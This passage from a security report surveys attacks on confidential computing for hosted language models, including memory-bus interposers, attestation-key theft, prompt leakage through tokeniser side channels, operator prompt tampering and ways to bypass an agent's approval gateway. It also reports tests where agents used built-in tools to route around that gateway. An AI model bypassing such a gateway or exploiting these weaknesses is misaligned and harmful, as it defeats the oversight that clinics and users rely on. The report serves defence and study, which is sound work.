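The price of the parts does not include the researchers' labour, but they have published DDRop's designs and firmware, so the next team will have less work to do. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must also control the server's software. Once the attacker has installed the board in one brief visit, the rest of the attack runs from that software.

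### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. An attacker who has extracted that key from a genuine processor can sign any measurement, along with the client's fresh random number and a public key the attacker chose. The client's usual checks then all succeed, even though the clinic's prompt goes to a machine with no protection.

Clients usually accept any genuine chip that runs approved code, so an attacker can extract the attestation key from a second-hand server instead of opening the one the clinic uses. The attacker can work in a private workshop for as long as necessary, so it hardly matters that TEE.fail slows the memory down. An outsider would still have to divert the clinic's traffic to the attacker's machine, but an operator could place that machine on its own network.

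SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use the stolen keys to undermine the confidential computing mode of NVIDIA's graphics chips. Model developers have even more to lose than the clinic. A key management service that accepts one forged attestation will release the key to the model's weights, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if it learns which machine the key came from.

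### The dispute over physical attacks

The chip makers consider physical attacks like these outside the scope of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail for this reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on an attack that requires access to the motherboard. Intel declined to assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, to WireTap or Battering RAM. It points out that a 2021 publication already described the limits of this memory encryption.

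There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks from the threat model, because an intruder who controls 10,000 hosts remotely cannot install a board in each of them, and locked cages and cameras deter most people who might try. Hardware protection remains valuable against remote intruders, other customers and administrators who never enter the data centre. Intel advises customers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

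Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, but the provider owns the server cages and security cameras. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get to a server, including through technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and orders from law enforcement. An interposer is physical evidence, but the operator can remove it from its own building before anyone else looks, leaving no trace for the clinic to find.

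AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places another physical attack outside the threat model but provides fixes for it anyway, starting in December 2025. AMD could fix that flaw with a firmware update, but stopping DDRop by adding freshness to the memory encryption would probably require new processors. Insisting on the latest firmware therefore does not protect a client from DDRop.

In practice, these products withstand an operator that attacks through software but does not tamper with its own hardware. The assumption that the operator will not tamper is fairly safe for a large cloud company whose technicians do not know which rack serves which customer, but much less safe for a small host that keeps a dozen servers in a room its founder can enter.

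### Attacks from the host's software

A protected virtual machine is mainly meant to keep out a malicious hypervisor, so vendors accept responsibility for most attacks through the host's software. These attacks require administrative control of the host but no special equipment. The operator already has that control, and an intruder may gain it remotely.

Some attacks misuse the hypervisor's ordinary duties. A hypervisor sends a virtual machine interrupts, which are signals that make it stop and deal with an event. In 2024, *HECKLER*, by Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, showed that malicious interrupts could break both the secrecy and the integrity of protected machines on AMD and Intel processors. Software attacks, like physical ones, can also exploit missing freshness, the lack of a guarantee that memory is up to date. In 2023, *CacheWarp* used software alone to return parts of a protected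 AMD machine's memory to an earlier state. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* discusses a newer report of a hypervisor setting that may cause the security processor to read outdated memory.

Several recent attacks interfere with AMD servers as they start. A table records which virtual machine owns each block of memory, but it provides no protection until the security processor has set it up. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, corrupts the table during setup, which lets the host turn on debug mode or bypass attestation. The server maker MiTAC Computing relays AMD's explanation that the attack exploits a race condition, a flaw that depends on two events overlapping in time.

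*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, achieved a similar result by changing how data travels inside the processor, so that the security processor treated its set-up work as complete when it was not. The attack succeeds every time and needs no code inside the victim's machine, according to Tom's Hardware. The same research project published *Mior* (2026) in September. Mior redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, and gives a malicious hypervisor the same powers to read memory, change it and forge attestations.

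AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists corrected firmware, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, for four series of server processors. The operator has to install the firmware but may also be the attacker, so AMD publishes the version numbers that clients should look for in an attestation. A clinic benefits from the fix only if its software rejects older versions.

On AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, a client cannot rely on those version numbers either. AMD derives each processor's signing keys from a secret root seed, R, by hashing it repeatedly. In simplified form, the seed for firmware version v is

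S(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R)

where the exponent is the number of times the processor applies the hash function H. The seed for version 11 takes 244 hashes and the seed for version 10 takes 245. Hashing the version 11 seed once more gives the version 10 seed, but nobody can feasibly go in the other direction. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore should not be able to sign as newer firmware.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted R itself, the secret stored in the chip's fuses. They used a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, and found that AMD had protected the fuses against reading but not properly against writing. They reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026. With R, an attacker can forge attestations for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released. The attack requires full control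 of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which an operator has. The forged attestations still belong to a Milan chip, so a cautious client can refuse all Milan chips.

Other flaws affect the processor while the protected machine is running. Many server processors run two programs on each core at once. *StackWarp* showed in 2026 that a host could use this sharing to disturb a protected machine on the same core, even on fully patched Zen 5 processors, then AMD's newest generation. The researchers recovered a private encryption key and bypassed a password login. Customers can refuse machines with core sharing turned on, because AMD's attestation reports the setting, but turning it off reduces the host's capacity somewhat.

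Attackers can also exploit microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's check on microcode updates used an insecure hash, which could let a host administrator load altered microcode. AMD (2026) issued fixes in May for further flaws, one of which could let an administrator run code on the security processor.

Side channels are particularly relevant to language models. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each word fragment in a table. TDXRay (2026), from UC San Diego, Google and the German research centre CISPA, reconstructed prompts word for word from inside a protected Intel machine by monitoring which parts of the processor's cache these lookups touched, without breaking any encryption. Padding the network traffic would not help, because the leak occurs inside the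 server. A tokeniser that touches memory in the same pattern for every prompt would close this leak, but it would be slower.

*SKYFALL* describes a more general leak on AMD processors. To save time, the cache uses a short hash of an address to predict where the data is. Two addresses can share a hash, and privileged software can exploit the collision to recover a protected machine's data.

| Attack | Guarantee lost | Known status |
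|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | AMD has released mitigations |
| StackWarp (2026) | Integrity | Turning off core sharing avoids it |
| Fabricked (2026) | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | AMD has released fixed firmware |
| Extraction of the Milan root seed (May 2026) | Attestation for every firmware version | Published with working code |
| Mior (September 2026) | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Published with source code |
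| SKYFALL (November 2026) | Secrecy | AMD has assigned CVE-2026-40671 |

All six attacks affect AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, because research groups often study one design in depth. The list does show how often the protection needs repair. An operator that stored the clinic's encrypted traffic usually could not use a new attack to decrypt it later, because the protected machine's temporary keys would be gone. But an operator that learned of a flaw before the chip maker did could read prompts as they arrived.

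### Connecting to the wrong machine

An attestation identifies the software and shows that the chip is genuine, but it usually does not identify the particular machine. Suppose the clinic intends to use a server in a guarded data centre, and an attacker runs the same approved software on a second server that contains an interposer. If the attacker diverts the connection to the second server, the clinic's client confirms that the chip is genuine and the measurement is correct, then sends the notes.

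Attested TLS is meant to combine the attestation check with setting up an encrypted connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to bind the attestation to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports the result and attributes it to the protocol's focus on software integrity instead of server location.

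Clients usually check the public key in the attestation, but this does not stop an attacker who has extracted the matching private key from the protected machine, perhaps through a side channel, because the attestation does not show that a second copy of the key exists. The attack requires control of the network path and, in this version, an earlier leak of the key. The attacker then receives whatever the client sends.

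SC Media reports that the flaw affects both Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and that CVE-2026-33697 is rated high severity. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections, which uses mathematical proof to check that a protocol meets a stated goal. The goal would have to include reaching the intended machine, because a proof that the client reached some genuine chip would not rule out a connection to the wrong one. SC Media also reports that researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, question whether the technology provides real digital sovereignty.

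### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

None of the publicly reported failures at private inference services in November 2026 required breaking a processor. Phala, one of the hosts in the canary study, sells only inference that runs inside TEEs. Miller reports that its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which allows testing without the full protection. The intruder also got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller argues that proper use of the TEE would have stopped the attack.

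Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. Phala had also suffered an attack on its control plane in June. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a bug that let an attacker change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and emailed the affected customers.

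OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, but Miller found no traffic from it after 11 November. Phala is apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Losing this traffic is the kind of penalty that should deter a careless operator, but it came only after someone had read customers' requests. Most of those customers had probably never checked an attestation, because they sent their prompts to the router as plaintext.

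At NEAR AI, another host, the protected machine was running the approved software, but that software was vulnerable. The server used SGLang, an open-source program for running models. One of SGLang's administrative functions, meant for updating weights, could execute incoming data as code. It was supposed to require a password, but NEAR had never set one. The function was reachable only from inside NEAR's systems until an attacker found a flaw in NEAR's proxy that let an outside request through.

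NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also took account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents running outside the TEE. Those agents lost their chat histories, settings and logs. NEAR replaced its credentials and fixed all its inference servers. A client that checked the attestation during the attack would have found nothing wrong, because the measurement records the code loaded at the start and does not change when an attacker exploits it later.

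The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR had not named the affected versions of SGLang or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. NEAR also had not said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses a model that NEAR hosts inside a TEE. Of these missing details, others running SGLang would have needed the version numbers most.

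Venice resells access to protected models and advertises end-to-end encryption, which should hide a conversation from Venice itself. The user's software encrypts the prompt for the TEE, and the TEE encrypts the answer with a key the user supplies. But that key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the field containing it on every request. A researcher who goes by KTibow pointed out that an insider, or anyone who breached the server, could substitute another key and read the answers. KTibow also argued that an intermediary could get the model to repeat the earlier conversation, which would expose the prompts.

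Nobody has shown that anyone exploited this flaw. An attacker would need only to control Venice's server, and the hardware, attestation and model would all work as designed. The client could fix the flaw by putting its key inside the encrypted message, where Venice could not change it without the TEE detecting the change. If the clinic had used such a service, its outgoing notes would have been encrypted for the right machine, but the reseller could have read the letter based on them.

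### How volunteer reviewers missed the flaws

All of this software was open to inspection. Four volunteer reviews since March had looked at the code with the Venice flaw and missed it, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, a Slovak hacker who had built an encrypting proxy for Venice. The reviews were not independent, because Bednar did two of them and the reviewers may have shared a method. Four independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of finding the flaw, would all have missed it only about 6% of the time.

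In the method Miller describes, a reviewer collects the attestation evidence and looks for places where the host could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without changing the attestation. This is a sensible way to look for a hidden program, but it is less likely to reveal that a reply key travels in the wrong part of a message, because in that case the attested program is exactly the one everybody reviewed.

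The reviewers came closer to catching the problem at NEAR. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image that NEAR has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outsiders away from them. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Each weakness it noted seemed to have another defence in front of it, but the attacker succeeded by combining two weaknesses.

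Miller blames the lack of a systematic approach. The only professional review of this software had been a 2025 audit by the security company zkSecurity, which covered dstack, an open-source layer that NEAR, Phala and, indirectly, Venice depend on. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of offers a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) for these systems, so someone who finds a flaw can either report it unpaid or sell it.

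### Repairs and their limits

The most direct repair for the memory attacks is to include a counter, n, that increases with every write:

C = E(K, a, n, P)

With a counter for each block, the same data encrypts differently each time, so an attacker cannot use a dictionary of ciphertexts. An old block fails verification because its counter is out of date. However, it is difficult to store the counters where an attacker cannot restore their old values too. A server with one terabyte of memory has about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes. At eight bytes each, the counters would occupy 125 gigabytes, far too much to keep inside the processor. The processor would have to store them in ordinary memory and protect them with further counters, arranged in a tree. If each counter block covers eight blocks below it, the tree needs about 12 levels, and a read may require checks at several of them.

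Early versions of SGX could use such a tree because they protected only about 128 megabytes. Intel's stronger integrity mode has less overhead. It attaches a check value to each block, which detects altered blocks, but an old block with its old check value still passes. Even full freshness protection would not fix side channels or vulnerable software, and operators would keep using existing servers for years.

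Evidence of a server's location addresses stolen keys and diverted connections. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a protected virtual machine to a known data centre, so that a second-hand server in a workshop could not pass as part of a large cloud. Intel suggests a similar scheme in which platform owners identify the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. Such evidence would help the clinic if it used a small host that rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the host could no longer substitute a machine of its own. The clinic would then be relying on the cloud company to guard the machines, so proof that the server is in that company's building would not help if the company itself were the suspect.

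Running less code inside the TEE would have helped NEAR, because its public service did not need a way for outsiders to replace the weights. But a smaller program is still exposed to flaws in the processor, and removing functions makes the service harder to maintain. Hosts could prevent Phala's mistake with less effort by having clients refuse any server in a test mode, provided the attestation includes the mode and the clients check it.

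Paid audits and bug bounties would bring in people with more time and a reason to combine small weaknesses into an attack. But an audit covers only one version, and NEAR has released dozens of images since July. It also covers only what the contract includes. An audit of dstack might not examine NEAR's missing password or its proxy, and an auditor who studied only the protected machine would not see Venice's server replacing the key.

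## Checking or hiding the computation with cryptography

The intruder at NEAR AI could observe requests because the machine running the model held them as readable text. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation avoid this by letting a model process a clinic's notes without its host being able to read them, but they don't show that the host ran the right model. Zero-knowledge proofs and re-execution can show that it did, but the host normally reads the notes to run the model. A clinic that completely distrusts its platform therefore needs both kinds of protection.

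### Computing on encrypted notes

With fully homomorphic encryption, the clinic encrypts its prompt under a key that only it holds, the host runs the model on the ciphertext, and the clinic decrypts the reply. Most such systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add and multiply them. This suits the weighted sums that make up most of a model's computation. CKKS cannot divide or compute exponentials directly, so the host must approximate those steps with long chains of additions and multiplications.

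Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's limited capacity for multiplications. When the capacity runs out, the host performs a bootstrap, a slow operation that restores it without decrypting anything. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured 0.37 seconds per bootstrap on an H100 GPU. Their system needs 1,072 bootstraps to generate one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. These take roughly 395 of the 544 seconds needed for each token. Processing the prompt beforehand takes another 4,630 seconds.

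Other researchers have run Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds to process a prompt of the same length on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method.

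Writing a reply is slower than reading a prompt because the model produces one token at a time. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100, an older GPU, and over two hours without a GPU. At 5.2 minutes per token, a 300-token letter would take 26 hours. The approximations reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.6%. Speed is the main obstacle, and Llama-3-8B is far smaller than the models a clinic would normally pay for.

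In many earlier systems, the host returns encrypted scores after each token, and the client decrypts them, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the host picks the token under encryption, so the client can go offline. The client must set the reply's length in advance, and the host then performs the same operations whatever the notes contain, so the reply's timing reveals nothing about them beyond the lengths of the prompt and reply.

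All these systems assume an honest-but-curious host. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude a malicious one, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for encrypted prompts, calls the semi-honest assumption common in this field. The assumption matters because a host can run any computation on a ciphertext. For example, the Llama-3-8B test by You and colleagues puts two public tokens before the 128 private ones, and Fan and colleagues describe how such a prefix keeps the model's internal numbers within a manageable range. A dishonest host could use a longer prefix to instruct the model to favour one private hospital. The clinic would decrypt a fluent referral with no sign of tampering.

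Homomorphic encryption would therefore stop the platform from reading the cardiology notes while the model works on them, but not from swapping the model, adding instructions or dropping the request. In Fan and colleagues' design, the host holds the weights in plaintext, so the encryption does not protect the model's developer. The protection ends when the clinic decrypts the reply. If the clinic then sends a tool call from the reply through the platform's gateway, the gateway has to read the call to apply the approval rule.

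### Splitting the notes between servers

Multi-party computation splits data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose a clinic splits a patient's blood pressure, 130, between two servers, and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. The clinic gives one server a random number, 613, and the other 517, because 613 + 517 = 1,130, which becomes 130. Each share on its own looks like a random three-digit number and reveals nothing about the patient.

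The servers can still calculate without either one learning the input or the result. To multiply the blood pressure by a weight of 3, each server triples its own share and keeps only the last three digits, giving 839 and 551. These add up to 1,390, and the last three digits are 390, which is 3 × 130.

Multiplying two secret numbers requires cooperation. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses Beaver triples. Suppose that the secrets are 6 and 7. The servers also hold shares of two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and of their product, 10, all prepared in advance and known to neither server. They reveal only the differences, 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 5 = 2, which look random. Each can then work out its share of

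10 + (4 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (4 × 2) = 42

Servers have to exchange messages for these multiplications, and functions such as exponentials need more elaborate exchanges. If one token took 1,600 rounds of messages and each round took 20 milliseconds, the servers would spend 32 seconds waiting. Yu and colleagues cite the paper on PUMA, a system for secure inference of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B. The "five minutes" in the paper's title is the time for one token. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes this general approach as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

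The secrecy depends on the servers not colluding. If they pool their shares of the blood pressure, they recover 130, and the clinic has no record that they did. Two companies may also rent machines from the same cloud provider, which could then read both shares from memory. Putting the servers in one building reduces the waiting time but makes a shared provider more likely. Talaria, the hybrid system by Huang and colleagues described earlier, splits data in a similar way but relies on hardware instead of a second company to keep the two parts separate.

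SecureRouter also assumes semi-honest servers, so nothing stops a server from adding 1 to its share, which would turn the blood pressure of 130 into 131. Protocols with malicious security can attach a tag to each value and split the tag between the servers. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key, which is also split between them. With a key of 7, the tag for 130 is 910. A server that changes the value to 131 must also add 7 to the tag, but it doesn't have the key. With three-digit numbers, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right number, and real systems use much larger numbers.

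Tags roughly double the data and the simple arithmetic, and preparing tagged Beaver triples can add much more work. The speeds quoted for semi-honest systems don't include this extra work. A host computing on homomorphically encrypted data would have to prove that it applied the right function to the ciphertexts, and the computation is already thousands of times slower than normal without that proof. Hidden test values like those of Sperling and Kulkarni need much less computation but have been tried only on a tiny model.

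For the clinic, semi-honest multi-party computation would stop either company from reading the notes by itself. A protocol with malicious security would also stop a single company from changing "penicillin" to "none" during the calculation. Either company could still halt the service.

Hiding prompts also hides misuse. *FuseFSS* (2026), which describes secure inference with two servers, acknowledges that its methods may complicate monitoring for abuse. It suggests limiting who can use the service and how often, and auditing outputs at the points where authorised parties may see them.

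### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a hosted model, it can show that a particular set of weights turns a particular prompt into a particular reply, without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that binds the developer to them without disclosing them.

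In *NanoZK* (2026), the host hashes the model's internal state after each layer. For each layer, it then proves that the committed weights turn one hashed state into the next. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that the commitment belongs to the advertised model, so verification fails if the host skipped or replaced a layer. Each layer's proof is a few kilobytes, and separate machines can prove different layers at once.

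Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose that a host claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The verifier can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million, and a wrong C almost always fails it. Proof systems extend this kind of random check to numbers the verifier never sees.

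Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the DeepProve system on three sizes of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proving how a model was trained, but it also gives times for proving the model's calculations on a 512-token text. These times cover only the operations in its proof.

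| Measured in | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | 104, 222 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a GPU |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds, and 2.4 seconds to verify |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens |

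The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. The last row is encouraging because a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long. Older estimates were much higher. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a calculation that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to produce commitments. That is probably far too pessimistic, because the weights need only one commitment and a single proof can cover a pass over the whole finished text. But even two minutes of proving is much longer than the few seconds the model takes to write a letter.

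*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster protocol that gives up some certainty. The host commits to all the intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the numbers and weights along one path through the network, which the client can check in about 12 milliseconds. A single check can miss a change elsewhere in the network, and a client that asks for many paths gradually collects pieces of the model.

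A full zero-knowledge proof would stop the clinic's platform from secretly using a cheaper model or rewriting a letter after the model produced it, as long as the clinic verifies the proof on its own computer. The platform would still see the notes in the prompt, because "zero-knowledge" here means only that the proof hides the model's weights from the clinic.

### Fingerprints and re-execution

A check that takes less computation is to run the model again on a trusted machine. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, reports that such checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation. Its verifiers could check a random sample and penalise failures, so a host that didn't know which replies they would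 check had a reason to be honest about all of them.

INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC. While generating a reply, the host records a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, by saving the positions and values of the 128 largest in the final layer. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method detected changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. It also reports that the fingerprints took less than a thousandth of the storage needed for the full activations.

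Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single pass mark was too lenient to detect small changes such as quantisation. A classifier they trained on the same kind of fingerprint detected a 4-bit copy of the model, so the weakness is mainly in the pass mark. They also designed a smaller fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which uses a random table shared by both sides to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers. It distinguished the 4-bit copy almost perfectly after two tokens.

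However, a fingerprint shows only that running the model over a text produces certain activations, not that the model wrote the text. A platform that changed "urgent" to "routine" in a referral could run the genuine model over the edited letter and submit a valid fingerprint. Fingerprints therefore work well against a host that wants to save money, because it would have to run the expensive model to produce them, but poorly against one that wants to alter a letter.

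Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, checks which tokens the host chose. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of the noise, so a host and verifier that use the same seed should nearly always pick the same token.

Suppose "urgent" scores 5.0 and "routine" scores 4.6, and the seed adds 0.1 to "urgent" and 0.9 to "routine". The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the next word should be "routine". If the reply has "urgent" instead, its total is 0.4 too low, a much larger gap than ordinary rounding would cause. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method reliably detected a 4-bit copy of the model within 300 tokens, although subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000. It would catch the edited referral if the verifier happened to check that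 letter.

All these checks require the weights. The clinic could check a host that runs an open model, but not one that runs Claude. Anthropic has Claude's weights but doesn't receive the clinic's prompts from Bedrock, so it couldn't replay them either. To check Claude, somebody would have to share the clinic's notes with another party or use only notes about invented patients.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid this by running the check inside a trusted execution environment at the host. The host divides the model into blocks of layers and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The client later chooses blocks at random, and the protected machine runs only those again. If the host changed k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of them, the chance of detection is about

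1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If a model is divided into eight blocks and each block independently has a 20% chance of being checked, the checks have an 83% chance of exposing a complete substitution but only a 20% chance of exposing a change to one block. The result also depends on the hardware attestation being genuine.

The host has to keep the intermediate numbers until the client decides what to check. Huang and colleagues' test attack recovered most of the text from unprotected numbers of this kind, so keeping this audit trail is hard to reconcile with a promise of zero data retention.

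### The tolerance between machines

A verifier can't insist on identical numbers because rounding can give honest machines different results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, it rounds to 100 after each step. If it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with the model's randomness turned off, produced 80 different replies.

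Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove these differences if the host and verifier use identical equipment. Otherwise, the verifier has to accept a range of results, and a dishonest host can hide changes inside that range. Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that one software package, run honestly, differed from their reference about as much as a setup that compressed part of the model's working memory to save resources. A verifier that accepts results from that package therefore can't reliably reject results from the compressed setup.

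A host might also use the tolerance to change what the model writes. Jin and colleagues calculated how much an attacker would have to change the activations to alter the output. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, some of these changes were no larger than normal rounding differences. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the attacks stood out. But 32-bit numbers take twice the memory, so making the check reliable would reduce the host's capacity. Jin and colleagues also point out that finding a suitable change takes time, which a host rarely has while a customer is waiting. A host would have more time if the model were running an agent that works overnight.

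*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model. If a challenger disputes a result, the two sides repeatedly divide the calculation until they isolate one operation on which they disagree. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, this takes three rounds. A mathematical bound on rounding error can settle the dispute, or a committee can repeat that operation and vote. The method needs 32-bit numbers, public weights and, if the committee votes, an honest majority.

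Yao and colleagues then tried to force models to choose a different next token without exceeding the tolerance. None of their attacks succeeded when the tolerance was based on measured differences between real GPUs, even after they tripled it. When it was based on one kind of mathematical bound, which allows much larger errors, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Even this low rate matters, because a host can test each attack privately and send the honest reply if it fails. A host that tried to change 100 tokens at that rate could expect about two successes, and the failed attempts would leave no evidence.

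Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the tolerance by using exact whole-number arithmetic. The host must first convert the model to this arithmetic, so the proof covers the converted model, not the version GPUs normally run.

### Binding the prompt and the reply

A proof that the model ran can be valid even if somebody edited the prompt first. If the platform adds an instruction to favour one private hospital, the genuine model will follow it, and the proof will be correct for the edited prompt. The proof therefore has to include a hash of the complete prompt, and the clinic has to compare that hash with one it calculated itself. This is difficult on a managed agent platform, because the platform adds the system prompt, the agent's memory and the results of tool calls, and the clinic would need a trustworthy copy of each.

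Tool results are the hardest part to check. If the platform changes an allergy from "penicillin" to "none" before the model sees it, the host can give a valid proof of every later calculation and the letter will still be dangerous. To catch the change, the clinic's database would have to sign its answer, and the proof would have to show that the model used the signed version.

The proof also has to fix the random seed. Otherwise, the platform could generate 50 correctly computed replies, choose the one that best suits it and prove only that one. The clinic can prevent this by choosing the seed itself, or by having each side commit to a random number before the run and combining the two numbers to make the seed.

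No proof can make the platform deliver a reply. If the clinic requires a matching proof with every letter, the platform can't substitute a forged letter, but it can withhold the genuine one and blame a network fault. Numbering the requests would let the clinic see which reply is missing, though not why. The proof also covers the model's computation only up to the tool call it writes, so it doesn't show that the gateway checked for a clinician's approval before sending the notes.

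## Keeping policy enforcement and logs out of the operator's hands

A malicious platform can run the right model, attach a valid proof to its reply and then send the letter without running the gateway. Whether the clinic's rule still holds depends on where the approval check runs. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the position of a check determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

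### Where to put the gateway

The clinic's gateway currently runs on the platform, which is a sensible place to stop a confused agent. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires permission for every tool call and relies on the platform to enforce this. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs an agent in a small virtual machine and signs a record of each decision about an outgoing connection, but it keeps the signing key on the same host. Both designs restrain a rogue agent, but an operator who controls the host can turn off either check and can use Tracekit Box's key to sign a record of a decision that was never made. Forough and colleagues warn that a privileged operator can bypass software-only defences without anyone noticing.

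If the gateway runs in attested hardware, the platform cannot change its code without changing the measurement. But the platform can bypass the gateway and send the letter from another program. This bypass fails only if the mail server requires a password or key that is held only inside the gateway.

The clinic could also run the gateway itself. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway designed to run on a separate machine to which the agent has no credentials. In tests of 15 models under eight attack scenarios, the models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the gateway blocked all the rest. But a gateway can block only the calls that pass through it. When two agent programs kept their own built-in tools, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway. A managed platform can bypass it in a similar way if the platform's connectors hold the clinic's passwords. The clinic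 also has to secure the gateway's server, because an intruder who takes it over can approve anything.

Finally, whoever receives the action can check the approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats its gateway as an extra layer that does not replace the receiving system's own authorisation. If a pharmacy refuses every prescription without a clinician's signature, a platform that skips the gateway still cannot get an unsigned prescription filled.

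| Where the check runs | How a malicious platform can get round it | What the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the platform | Turn it off or invent an approval | Nothing extra |
| In attested hardware | Send the action from another program | Attestation checks, and credentials that only the gateway holds |
| On the clinic's server | Use a connector that holds the clinic's credentials | A secure server, and no such connectors |
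| At the receiver | Find a receiver that does not check | Receivers that verify approvals |

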